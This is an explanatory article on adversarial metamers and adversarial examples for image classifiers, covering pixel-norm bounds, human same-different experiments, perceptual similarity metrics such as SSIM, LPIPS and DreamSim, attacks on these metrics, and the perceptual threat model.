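# Adversarial metamers and perceptual definitions of adversarial examples

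## Two ways in which people and classifiers can disagree about images

An adversarial metamer is one of a pair of images that people cannot tell apart but that an image classifier labels differently. A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list of categories. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of a cat "tabby" or "Persian". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings come from training on photographs that people have labelled.

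People and a classifier can disagree about what an image shows or, more basically, about whether two images are the same. A classifier may give different labels to images that look identical to people, or respond identically to images in which people see quite different things. Research on these cases draws on older work on adversarial examples in machine learning and on metamers in the science of colour vision.

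### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input altered or chosen to make a classifier mislabel it, though people would still label it correctly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which describes a search for small changes to test photographs that maximise a network's prediction error. These changes could switch the network's label almost at will. Other networks, including some trained on different photographs, also misclassified many of the altered images.

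Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. An image is a list of pixel values, a change to it is a list of differences, and a norm turns that list into a single number. Suppose a grey image of three pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes from (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.46, 0.50). The differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest difference, ignoring sign, which here is 0.04. If all three pixels had changed by 0.04, the L-infinity norm would still be 0.04, but the L2 norm would rise to about 0.069. A limit on the L-infinity norm therefore caps the change to each pixel separately, regardless of how many pixels change.

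A norm bound, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change. Researchers often state it in multiples of 1/255 because ordinary digital images store each value as one of 256 levels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an account of why tiny changes can do so much. Suppose a classifier simply multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. For three pixels that is 3εm. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same ε moves the sum by 150,528εm, while the L-infinity norm of the change is still only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they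 turned the idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the error, and the attack changes every pixel by ε in that direction. With an ε of 0.007, the attack changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. GoogLeNet was a leading classifier at the time.

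The threat model is the set of changes an attacker can make. In most of this literature, the attacker can change the original into any image within ε of it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence: train the model on attacked inputs, made afresh as training goes on, with their correct labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal in a general form:

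$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the threat model, δ one allowed change and L the error. The inner part searches for the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to keep the average error low under these changes. The inner search used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and, after each one, brings the change back into S if it has left. Against the strongest attacks tried, the best MNIST network labelled more than 89% of images correctly, and a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, labelled 46% correctly. Such figures are called robust accuracies. A robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a threat model.

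If the error is small for every change in S, the set of allowed changes, then none of those changes works as an attack. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, so the choice of S matters a lot. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity between images, considered the L-infinity bound a natural choice, and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

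### Metamers in human vision

Vision scientists studied perceptual sameness long before that. A full description of a light needs a number for every wavelength in it, but the eye has only three types of colour receptor, called cones. Each cone adds up the light that reaches it, weighted by its sensitivity to each wavelength, and passes on only the total. The eye therefore reduces the whole spectrum to three totals, and many different spectra produce the same three. For example, a pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green have different spectra, but they look identical if they produce the same three totals.

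Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given observer cannot tell apart. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, follow earlier historians in tracing the idea to Isaac Newton and the word to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. They also explain that once two lights have produced the same cone responses, no later stage of the visual system can recover the difference.

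Whether cones can distinguish two spectra depends on the observer, because cones and the filtering in front of them differ from person to person. The experiment in *Form vision from melanopsin in humans* required pairs of spectra that cones could not distinguish. The researchers calculated a pair for a theoretical standard observer, then made 170 slight variants of it to find a match for each participant.

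The visual system also loses spatial detail, mostly away from the centre of gaze, where it seems to keep local averages over regions that widen with distance from the centre. Broderick and colleagues generated images that match a photograph only in these averages. When the regions were small enough, most observers who looked at the centre could not tell such an image from the photograph, although the pixel values differed greatly. Texture has a similar effect. For example, two samples of white noise can differ at nearly every pixel and still look alike.

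Results like this depend on which images people compare. Earlier work had reported metamers with averaging regions about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze, but its observers compared generated images only with one another. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019), observers compared generated images with the original photographs and easily told them apart. For scenes with faces, buildings or long edges, they could still tell them apart when the regions were half as wide as in the earlier work.

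### Measuring what people can tell apart

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that people detect at a stated rate, often half the time. For many sensations, it is roughly proportional to the starting level of the stimulus (Weber's law). To find it, experimenters vary the size of the change and record how often people report it. The detection rate rises gradually as the change gets larger, so no sharp threshold separates visible changes from invisible ones, and the stated rate is a convention.

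A same-different experiment is the simplest way to collect the reports. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small patch of a photograph for one second, then a distorted version for one second after a 250-millisecond gap, and asked whether the two were the same. Each person judged 160 of these pairs plus 40 check pairs, 32 of them identical and 8 with heavy noise on one patch. The checks are needed to tell detection from guessing, because someone who answers "different" to 60% of the distorted pairs is detecting something if they give that answer to only 10% of the identical pairs, but is guessing if they give it to 60% of those too.

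Other designs do not need to correct for a habit of answering "different". Wallis and colleagues showed three images in a row and asked for the odd one out, so guessing would be right one time in three. Broderick and colleagues flashed two images for 200 milliseconds each and asked which half had changed. Longer viewing, or freedom to move the eyes, could make the difference visible in either kind of "metamer" pair. A claim that people cannot tell two images apart therefore applies only to certain people, under certain viewing conditions, at a certain rate.

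### The two cells of disagreement

Given a test for whether two images look the same to people, one can sort pairs of images by the result and by whether the model's response differs.

| | Model responds differently | Model responds the same |
|---|---|---|
| **People see no difference** | Disagreement: adversarial metamers | Agreement: two copies of a photograph with an unnoticeable change that leaves the label alone |
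| **People see a difference** | Agreement: a cat and a lorry, with different labels | Disagreement: inputs that only the model treats as the same |

Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* illustrates adversarial metamers with two pictures of a cat. Most people cannot tell them apart, according to the caption, but MobileNetV2, a compact classifier designed for phones, labels one "tabby" and the other "persian". Kamberov calls images like these adversarial doppelgängers, a term defined formally in terms of what a person can tell apart at a given time.

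In the opposite case, a classifier treats two images as the same when people see them as different. Sharing a label is usually not a fault, since two visibly different tabbies should both be labeled "tabby". The disagreement begins when the classifier's responses to the two images match more closely than a correct shared label requires. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) looks for such matches by adjusting any starting image over 3,000 steps until all 1,000 of a network's category scores are close to those for another image, with no limit on how much the pixels may change. A model metamer is a related kind of input that matches the network's internal activations for another image at a chosen stage.

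Kamberov's other illustration falls outside both cells of disagreement. It shows a photograph that MobileNetV2 labels "Labrador" and the same photograph after a fast gradient sign attack, which MobileNetV2 labels "Weimaraner". The alteration is plainly visible, and people and the classifier agree that the two images differ. They disagree about what the second image shows, since a person still sees a Labrador. The second image is an ordinary adversarial example, not an adversarial metamer, and Kamberov holds that the vast majority of known adversarial examples are like it.

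### Three claims behind the word "imperceptible"

Writers on adversarial examples often call a change imperceptible, which can mean that the pixel change is small, that people cannot tell the two images apart, or that people still see the same class of thing. One hypothetical picture is enough to show how these claims differ. It is a colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, of a Labrador in front of a plain grey wall. The dog's collar tag bears the number 3, and a television showing static fills a quarter of the frame.

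- Add faint stripes to the wall, each pixel moving by 8/255. The L-infinity norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is at most 12.2. The change is small by the usual standard, but regular stripes on a plain surface are easy to see. The dog is still a Labrador.
- Replace the static with fresh static. The L2 norm is now about 79 and some pixels go from nearly black to nearly white. If the dots are fine and the two versions appear briefly, one after the other, nobody can tell which is which.
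- Darken six white pixels on the tag so that the 3 becomes an 8. The L2 norm is about 4.2, the smallest of the lot. For a classifier whose job is to read the tag, the correct answer has changed.

If a person cannot tell two images apart, that person will see the same class in both. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues draw the stimuli indistinguishable from a reference as a set inside the larger set that people put in the same class. This is the only safe inference among the three claims that the difference between two images has a small norm, that people cannot tell them apart, and that people put them in the same class. In particular, a small norm guarantees neither of the other two.

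The literature has conflated the two kinds of disagreement from the start. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* calls its changes imperceptible and assumes that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes changes "so small that a human correctly recognizes the images", which links the size of a change to the class a person assigns. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) moves from pairs that look identical to the human eye to pairs whose difference has a very small norm, as if the second were a mathematical restatement of the first.

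In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separated indistinguishable changes from content-preserving ones. An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes must leave no difference that a person could detect by comparing the result with the original, while one limited to content-preserving changes can make any change that leaves the content intact. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will not mind those changes. They also described a looser limit, the non-suspicious input, which only has to look like a real input and has no original to match.

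Several recent studies of "imperceptibility" measure something close to that looser limit. For *SCOOTER* (2025), participants rated how modified each of 106 images looked on its own, and might never see the original of an altered image. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) likewise asked whether each image was perturbed, after presenting 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that handle both images and text, people flagged 42% of altered images at a bound of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. People can miss an alteration when they see an image alone but notice it when they compare the image with its original, so these rates do not contradict Kamberov's view that most adversarial examples are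 easy to discriminate.

A second test in the paper shows that the same norm bound can allow very different amounts of visible change. Participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a norm bound of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% from each of two others.

Formal definitions in this field differ in which claim they formalise. Norm bounds limit only the size of the pixel change. Kamberov's doppelgängers formalise the claim that people cannot tell two images apart. Perceptual metrics, which are formulas or networks that estimate how different two images look, approximate that claim with a number, so attacks within a perceptual distance are subject to the estimate's errors. Tests that ask people to recognise model metamers concern the class people see, as do invariance-based adversarial examples,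 which are inputs changed so that people give them a new label while the model keeps the old one. Adversarial training also relies on the class staying the same. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. That rule would copy the wrong label for the dog's tag after its 3 was changed into an 8.

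## Measuring how different two images look

Pixel norms are popular largely because they are quick to compute and easy to reason about. They are poor measures of visible difference, because they give large values to some barely noticeable changes and small values to some obvious ones. Perceptual metrics follow human judgements more closely, but attackers can fool them too.

### Pixel norms fail in both directions

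Suppose a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows only a picket fence. The pickets have the value 0.8 in all three colour channels and the gaps have 0.2, and each picket and gap is four pixels wide. If the fence shifts sideways by one pixel, only the columns at the edges of the pickets change. That is one column in four, and every value in those columns changes by 0.6. The L2 norm of the change is √(37,632 × 0.36), or about 116.4, yet someone who saw the two photographs one after the other would probably not notice a difference.

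Erasing the fence to leave a flat grey of 0.5 everywhere changes all 150,528 values by 0.3, so the L2 norm is √(150,528 × 0.09), which is again 116.4. By this measure, nudging the fence by one pixel is as large a change as removing it. The L-infinity norm is 0.6 for the nudge and 0.3 for the removal, which is the wrong order.

The L2 norm is also a poor guide to how noticeable smaller changes are. Lowering the blue value of every pixel by 0.05 has an L2 norm of 11.2, but it only gives the scene a slightly warmer tint that is easy to miss. A dark mark three pixels square on one picket stands out against the pale wood, even though its L2 norm is only 3.1.

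Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look similar. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite 32-by-32-pixel photographs of a dog and a horse that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. A classifier then labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. At least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43. An attacker held to the usual norm bounds could not produce these images, and defences designed for those bounds fail against them.

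To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online. Each person saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a classifier, and a third saw images altered about as much to fool people as well as the classifier. For handwritten digits, the researchers limited the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, and a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor. For small photographs, a program searched for the third group's images at a fixed L2 or L-infinity distance from the original.

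| Size of the change | Correct labels, unaltered images | Correct labels, altered to fool the classifier | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the most striking case, hand edits to 4.48% of the pixels, slightly fewer than the attack program changed, made people confidently misread almost every digit. The L-infinity result is weaker evidence against current practice because its bound of 0.1, about 25/255, is roughly three times the 8/255 that *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives as typical for such photographs.

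Participants in this study named what they saw and never compared two images. People can give the same name to images they can easily tell apart, so the experiment can show that a bound is too loose, but not that any bound is tight enough. It also does not show that published adversarial examples are plainly visible. Sharif and colleagues claim only that the bounds would permit visible ones.

One defence of norms is that a bound may only need to preserve the correct label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares norms by that standard on handwritten digits. The L0, L1 (the sum of absolute differences) and L2 norms all place some digits of different classes, such as a 4 and a 9, closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The L-infinity norm does better because turning one digit into another usually requires changing at least one pixel from nearly black to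 nearly white. This advantage is much smaller for photographs, where the difference between two classes can be faint.

Another fix keeps the norm but also allows other kinds of change. Jordan and colleagues combined bounded noise with small shifts, rotations and warps, each under its own limit, and proved that noise and warping together can reach images that neither can reach alone. But someone still has to think of every kind of change that people overlook. Allowing more kinds of change also does not fix a limit that is too loose. If a noise bound allows visible changes, so does any rule that accepts either bounded noise or a small rotation.

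### Comparing local structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small windows of two images by their statistics:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average value in a window, σ² is the variance, σ_xy is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. The first factor compares brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern, since the covariance is high only if light and dark fall in the same places.

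SSIM is a real improvement in the fence example. With the usual constants and windows that span whole pickets and gaps, the score is about 0.01 for removing the fence and about 0.5 for the one-pixel shift. However, 0.5 is very low for a change that hardly anyone would see.

In real photographs, Sharif and colleagues found both low SSIM scores for images that look alike and high scores for images that look different. The slightly rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original, while photographs of two different animals scored 0.89. When uniform noise was added to one of those animal photographs, the noisy copy scored 0.77 against its original, lower than the photograph of the other animal.

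SSIM also did no better than the L2 norm in a large comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They showed people a patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. A metric's score was the average share of people who agreed with its choice, so choosing a version that four out of five people picked scored 80%. L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, where guessing would score 50%. SSIM did even worse on satellite images. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) cites an earlier study with 11,524 human judgements in which SSIM was near chance.

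### Comparing activations

Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Their metric is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It uses a convolutional network, in which each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle, and the grid records where in the image the pattern occurs. At any one position, a layer therefore has a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS turns these numbers into a distance as follows:

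1. Run both images through the network and record the activations g_l(x) at each of L chosen layers.
2. At every position, divide the list of channel values by its L2 norm, so that each list has length 1. Call the result ĝ_l(x).
3. Divide the values in layer l by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid. Without this step, layers with large grids would dominate.
4. Join the values from all layers into one long vector φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the vectors for the two images.

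In symbols:

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

For example, at a position with two channels, step 2 turns activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both into (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. It turns (4, 3) into (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 from the other two. The metric therefore depends only on the relative sizes of the channels' activations at each position, not on how strongly the network responds there.

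This version of the formula comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which uses it to bound attacks and training. The original sums squared differences without taking the root, and multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements. It has 1,472 of these weights for VGG, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues tried.

In the comparison that gave L2 63.2%, three networks trained to classify photographs scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any such weighting. A typical person would score only 73.9%, because people often disagree about which patch is closer. Networks trained on unlabelled images did about as well as the classifiers, while networks with random weights did much worse. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that networks develop a human-like measure of visual similarity as a by-product of learning other visual tasks. Another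 of their results fits this view. Whole networks retrained on the human judgements improved on the kinds of distortion used in training but did worse on the output of real image-processing programs.

### What later metrics measure

DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity, 2020) applies a comparison like SSIM's to network activations. For each channel, it compares the average response over the whole image, which captures texture, and the pattern of responses across the image. Comparing averages makes it less sensitive to where the details fall in two samples of the same texture.

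Newer metrics use much larger networks. CLIP, for example, was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an input. The cosine similarity of two images' embeddings measures how alike the images are, and is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three such networks and defines distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements about synthetic images that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of objects. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamSim matches human judgements on 96.2% of NIGHTS but on only 73.1% of Zhang and colleagues' patches.

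The two scores measure different things. The images in a NIGHTS triplet are visibly different, and the task is to say which two have more in common. Doing this well is useful for finding similar pictures in a collection, but it is little evidence that a metric can predict whether a person could tell two nearly identical images apart. A metric could get better at NIGHTS while getting worse at detecting barely visible noise.

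The best results of 2026 are also mostly for visible differences. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops of a real texture as more similar than a real crop and a synthetic one. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS. The human judgements used to train these metrics record which image is closer, but not by how much. *UniSlider* (2026) therefore asked people which of two edits had changed a picture more, over 15 scenes, and built a scale of perceived change from the answers. DreamSim and a newer metric, TPIPS, followed that scale best, ahead of LPIPS and CLIP. Encouragingly, the distances also grew roughly in proportion to perceived change, but the study did not test barely visible edits.

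*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) questions whether one number can describe similarity. A red circle, for example, matches a red square in colour but a blue circle in shape. The paper's metric, TPIPS, therefore takes a text prompt that names the aspect to compare. The researchers also collected a million judgements on 25,000 triplets. People also differ in how they judge similarity, and existing metrics reproduce individual users' judgements poorly, so *CLPIPS* (2026) retrains LPIPS on people's own rankings.

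The first of these problems is less serious for adversarial metamers, because "Are these the same?" has a correct answer whichever aspect the viewer attends to. Zhang and colleagues added a same-different test to their study for that reason, and metrics that did well at choosing the closer patch also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.928 across methods. But the scoring uses only the order of the distances. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that a metric ranks the pairs from most to least similar and scores well if the pairs that people most often call the same come first. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the score unchanged, so a metric can score well even if no one knows which distance marks the limit of what people can see.

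### A same-different study of adversarial images

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a same-different study on adversarial changes. Each pair contained a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and a version altered by an attack. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each. Five came from earlier work and included norm-bounded noise, warping and recolouring, while the other two used LPIPS to bound the change. Online workers judged the pairs using Zhang and colleagues' procedure, seeing each image for one second with a 250-millisecond blank in between.

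The study gathered about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had more false alarms. Its participants answered "same" to 70.4% of the check pairs, although 80% were identical, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared each attack's average LPIPS distance with its perceptibility, meaning the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, a small classifier from 2012. Even with a randomly weighted network, LPIPS correlated better with perceptibility than the L2 norm did. LPIPS also gave similar distances to different kinds of attack that were about equally visible, whereas pixel norms gave very different ones. The practical argument for LPIPS is that one bound can cover noise, warping and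 recolouring together.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about single images, because it relates averages, and seven attacks at three strengths give at most 21 averages. Suppose people always noticed an attack on half of its images and never on the other half. Its perceptibility would be 50%, and the correlation would be the same whether LPIPS separated the two halves perfectly or not at all. The 0.94 correlation is also the highest from several networks tried on the same data, which inflates it slightly, though Zhang and colleagues had also found that AlexNet performed best.

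The study also doesn't give a threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues define the ideal threat model as all changes whose true perceptual distance is below a threshold, which they say may depend on the image. Noise that is invisible in a photo of gravel may be obvious on a clear sky. Five judgements per pair are too few to locate the limit for any one photograph, since the measured detection rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

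How the images are shown also affects whether people notice a difference. If one image replaces another with no gap, the pixels that differ flicker, and the flicker attracts attention. A blank screen between them hides the flicker, and the viewer has to compare the second image with a memory of the first. Someone who sees the images side by side can compare the same spot in both for as long as they like, so an attack that people miss in this study may be easy to find that way.

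### Changes that fool the metrics

A metric that compares activations gives a distance of zero to any two images with the same activations, however different they look. Researchers can find such images with a search much like the one for model metamers. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to bring its CLIP embedding as close as possible to a photograph's. The result looked like noise to a person, although its embedding was similar to the photograph's.

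It is just as easy to make a metric assign a large distance to two images that look nearly identical. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered 500 photographs to move their DreamSim embeddings as far as possible, limiting each change to an L2 norm of 1.0. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a typical change of about 0.0026 per value, less than the 1/255 step between adjacent levels in an 8-bit image. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy was about 0.6, which is more typical of photographs with quite different contents.

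Errors like these can reverse a metric's ranking. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' triplets for which everyone had agreed which distorted patch was closer to the original. They altered the closer patch until the metric rated it as further away than the other. Their main attack used projected gradient descent and could change each pixel value by at most about 4/255. Of the triplets that each metric had initially ranked as people did, the attack reversed 78% for the AlexNet version of LPIPS, 54% for SSIM, 24% for the L2 norm and 21% for DISTS. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% for LPIPS and 67% for DISTS, but only 18% for SSIM.

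Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and did not test this on participants. On patches of 64 by 64 pixels, one altered pixel might well be visible. But even if people can see the change, a reversal is still an error as long as the change doesn't alter which patch they find closer, and one pixel is unlikely to change a unanimous preference.

Measures that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to attack. Before the attack, LPIPS ranked 92.4% of the triplets as people did, compared with 79.7% for L2, but the attack reversed far more of LPIPS's correct rankings. DISTS agreed well with people and also resisted attack, at least the main one. On larger images (256 by 256 pixels) from another collection, that attack reversed 73.3% of LPIPS's correct rankings but only 3.7% of DISTS's.

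LPIPS can fail even without an attacker. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that it reacts to a shift of one pixel, the same change that makes pixel norms look so bad. Ghildyal and Liu had earlier redesigned LPIPS's network to reduce this effect.

### Judging one network with another

Using LPIPS to decide whether an adversarial change is visible means using one network to judge another's errors. A tiny change could greatly alter the activations of both the classifier and the network inside LPIPS. If people see no difference, the two images are adversarial metamers, but LPIPS gives them a large distance. The bound then excludes them, so they do not count as a failure of the classifier, even though the bound was meant to capture such pairs. If LPIPS errs in the other direction, the bound includes changes that people can plainly see.

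This worry is almost as old as the study of adversarial examples. Sharif and colleagues quote Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who found such examples disappointing because computer vision already used the distance between two images' network activations to approximate how different the images look.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how many errors the two networks share. Ghildyal and Liu give some indication, although they tested whether attacks transfer between metrics, not between metrics and classifiers. They warped 2,726 images to fool LPIPS, then scored the same images with other metrics. The warping reversed 6% of DISTS's correct rankings and 31% of those of PIM, a metric trained on successive video frames. After 20 further steps of pixel noise, also aimed at LPIPS, the rates were 33% and 39%. Different networks therefore share some of their errors, but far from all.

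Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, derive a description of each image by solving a weighted least-squares problem, with no neural network or training data. A metric like this cannot inherit errors from a classifier's training, but it may still have errors of its own. SSIM also uses no network, and projected gradient descent reversed more than half of its correct rankings.

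Another approach is to train the metric to resist attack. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS made with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues similarly trained CLIP to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original. The table shows how often several metrics choose the same image as people do, before and after an attack that changes each pixel value in the reference image by at most 4/255.

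| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, under attack | Patches, no attack | Patches, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, version trained for the widest margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

On NIGHTS, robust CLIP keeps most of its accuracy. Robust training raised its agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.6%, before any tuning on human judgements. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. When they repeated the search that started from a grey image, robust CLIP produced recognisable versions of the photograph, whereas ordinary CLIP had produced noise.

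Robust metrics are already useful for filtering images. In one test, an attacker altered pornographic images by up to 8/255 to make them resemble harmless ones. The attack reduced the share caught by a DreamSim filter from 95.6% to 5.4%, and the share caught by a robust CLIP filter from 92.2% to 75.0%.

Results are worse on the patches, which are closer to the question of what people can tell apart. Under attack, robust CLIP agrees with people only 30.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This is partly because many of these triplets are close calls, so a small change to an image is enough to reverse the metric's choice. Even so, no metric in the comparison resists attack as well on fine visual differences as it does on objects and poses.

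Ghazanfari and colleagues went further and built a metric with a mathematical guarantee. LipSim uses a network f whose output can never move further than its input. This property is called being 1-Lipschitz:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Every embedding also has length 1, so the distance between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their embeddings. Changing the first image by δ then changes the distance by

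$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|=|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The last step holds because f(x₂) has length 1 and f is 1-Lipschitz. A tiny change to an image therefore can't produce the kind of large jump in distance that occurred with DreamSim.

The same reasoning protects rankings. Let M be the gap between the distances from a reference image to two candidates, x₀ and x₁. A change δ to the reference can shrink that gap by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the candidates' embeddings. The ranking is therefore safe against every change smaller than

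$$R=\frac{M}{\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert_2}$$

If the gap is 0.1 and the embeddings are 0.5 apart, no change with an L2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the ranking.

The version of LipSim with the strongest guarantees agrees with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Its agreement is proven to hold on 66.4% of NIGHTS under any change with an L2 norm up to 36/255 (about 0.14), and on 23.5% under any change up to 108/255 (about 0.42). These changes are very small compared with the dark mark on the picket, which had a norm of 3.1, and the one-pixel shift of the fence, which had a norm more than 270 times the larger limit.

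LipSim's guarantee also relies on the pixel norm that perceptual metrics were supposed to replace. It covers changes within an L2 ball, but not a shift, a tint or the replacement of one sample of television static with another. Nor does it ensure that the metric is correct, since a network that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the guarantee while rating all images identical. LipSim avoids this because it is trained first to imitate DreamSim and then on human judgements from NIGHTS, but this means its measure of similarity still comes from the kind of network whose errors it was meant to avoid.

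Human judgements are the only check that does not depend on another model, and Sharif and colleagues recommended using them alongside any metric. Laidlaw and colleagues collected human judgements for two attacks bounded by LPIPS, which directly tested whether the bound allows changes that people notice. Their study was less able to test for the opposite error, where a metric rules out changes that people cannot see, because none of its seven attacks was designed to raise the LPIPS distance while leaving the image looking the same. To measure how many adversarial metamers a perceptual bound excludes, researchers would have to search for them without the bound and show the results to people.

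## Attacking and training classifiers within a perceptual distance

An imperfect perceptual metric can still usefully limit attackers if the changes it allows are closer to what people overlook than those a pixel norm allows. In 2019, Jordan and colleagues proposed using LPIPS and SSIM for this purpose, though their attacks still combined hand-picked kinds of change such as noise and warping. A year later, Laidlaw and colleagues searched for any misclassified image within a given LPIPS distance of a photograph, and trained classifiers on the images they found.

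### The neural perceptual threat model

Suppose f is a classifier and x is a photograph with the correct label y. Ideally, an attacker would have to find an image x′ that f mislabels and whose true perceptual distance from x is too small for people to notice. But only people can measure that distance, and a search may have to check hundreds of candidates for every photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced it with LPIPS:

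$$f(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

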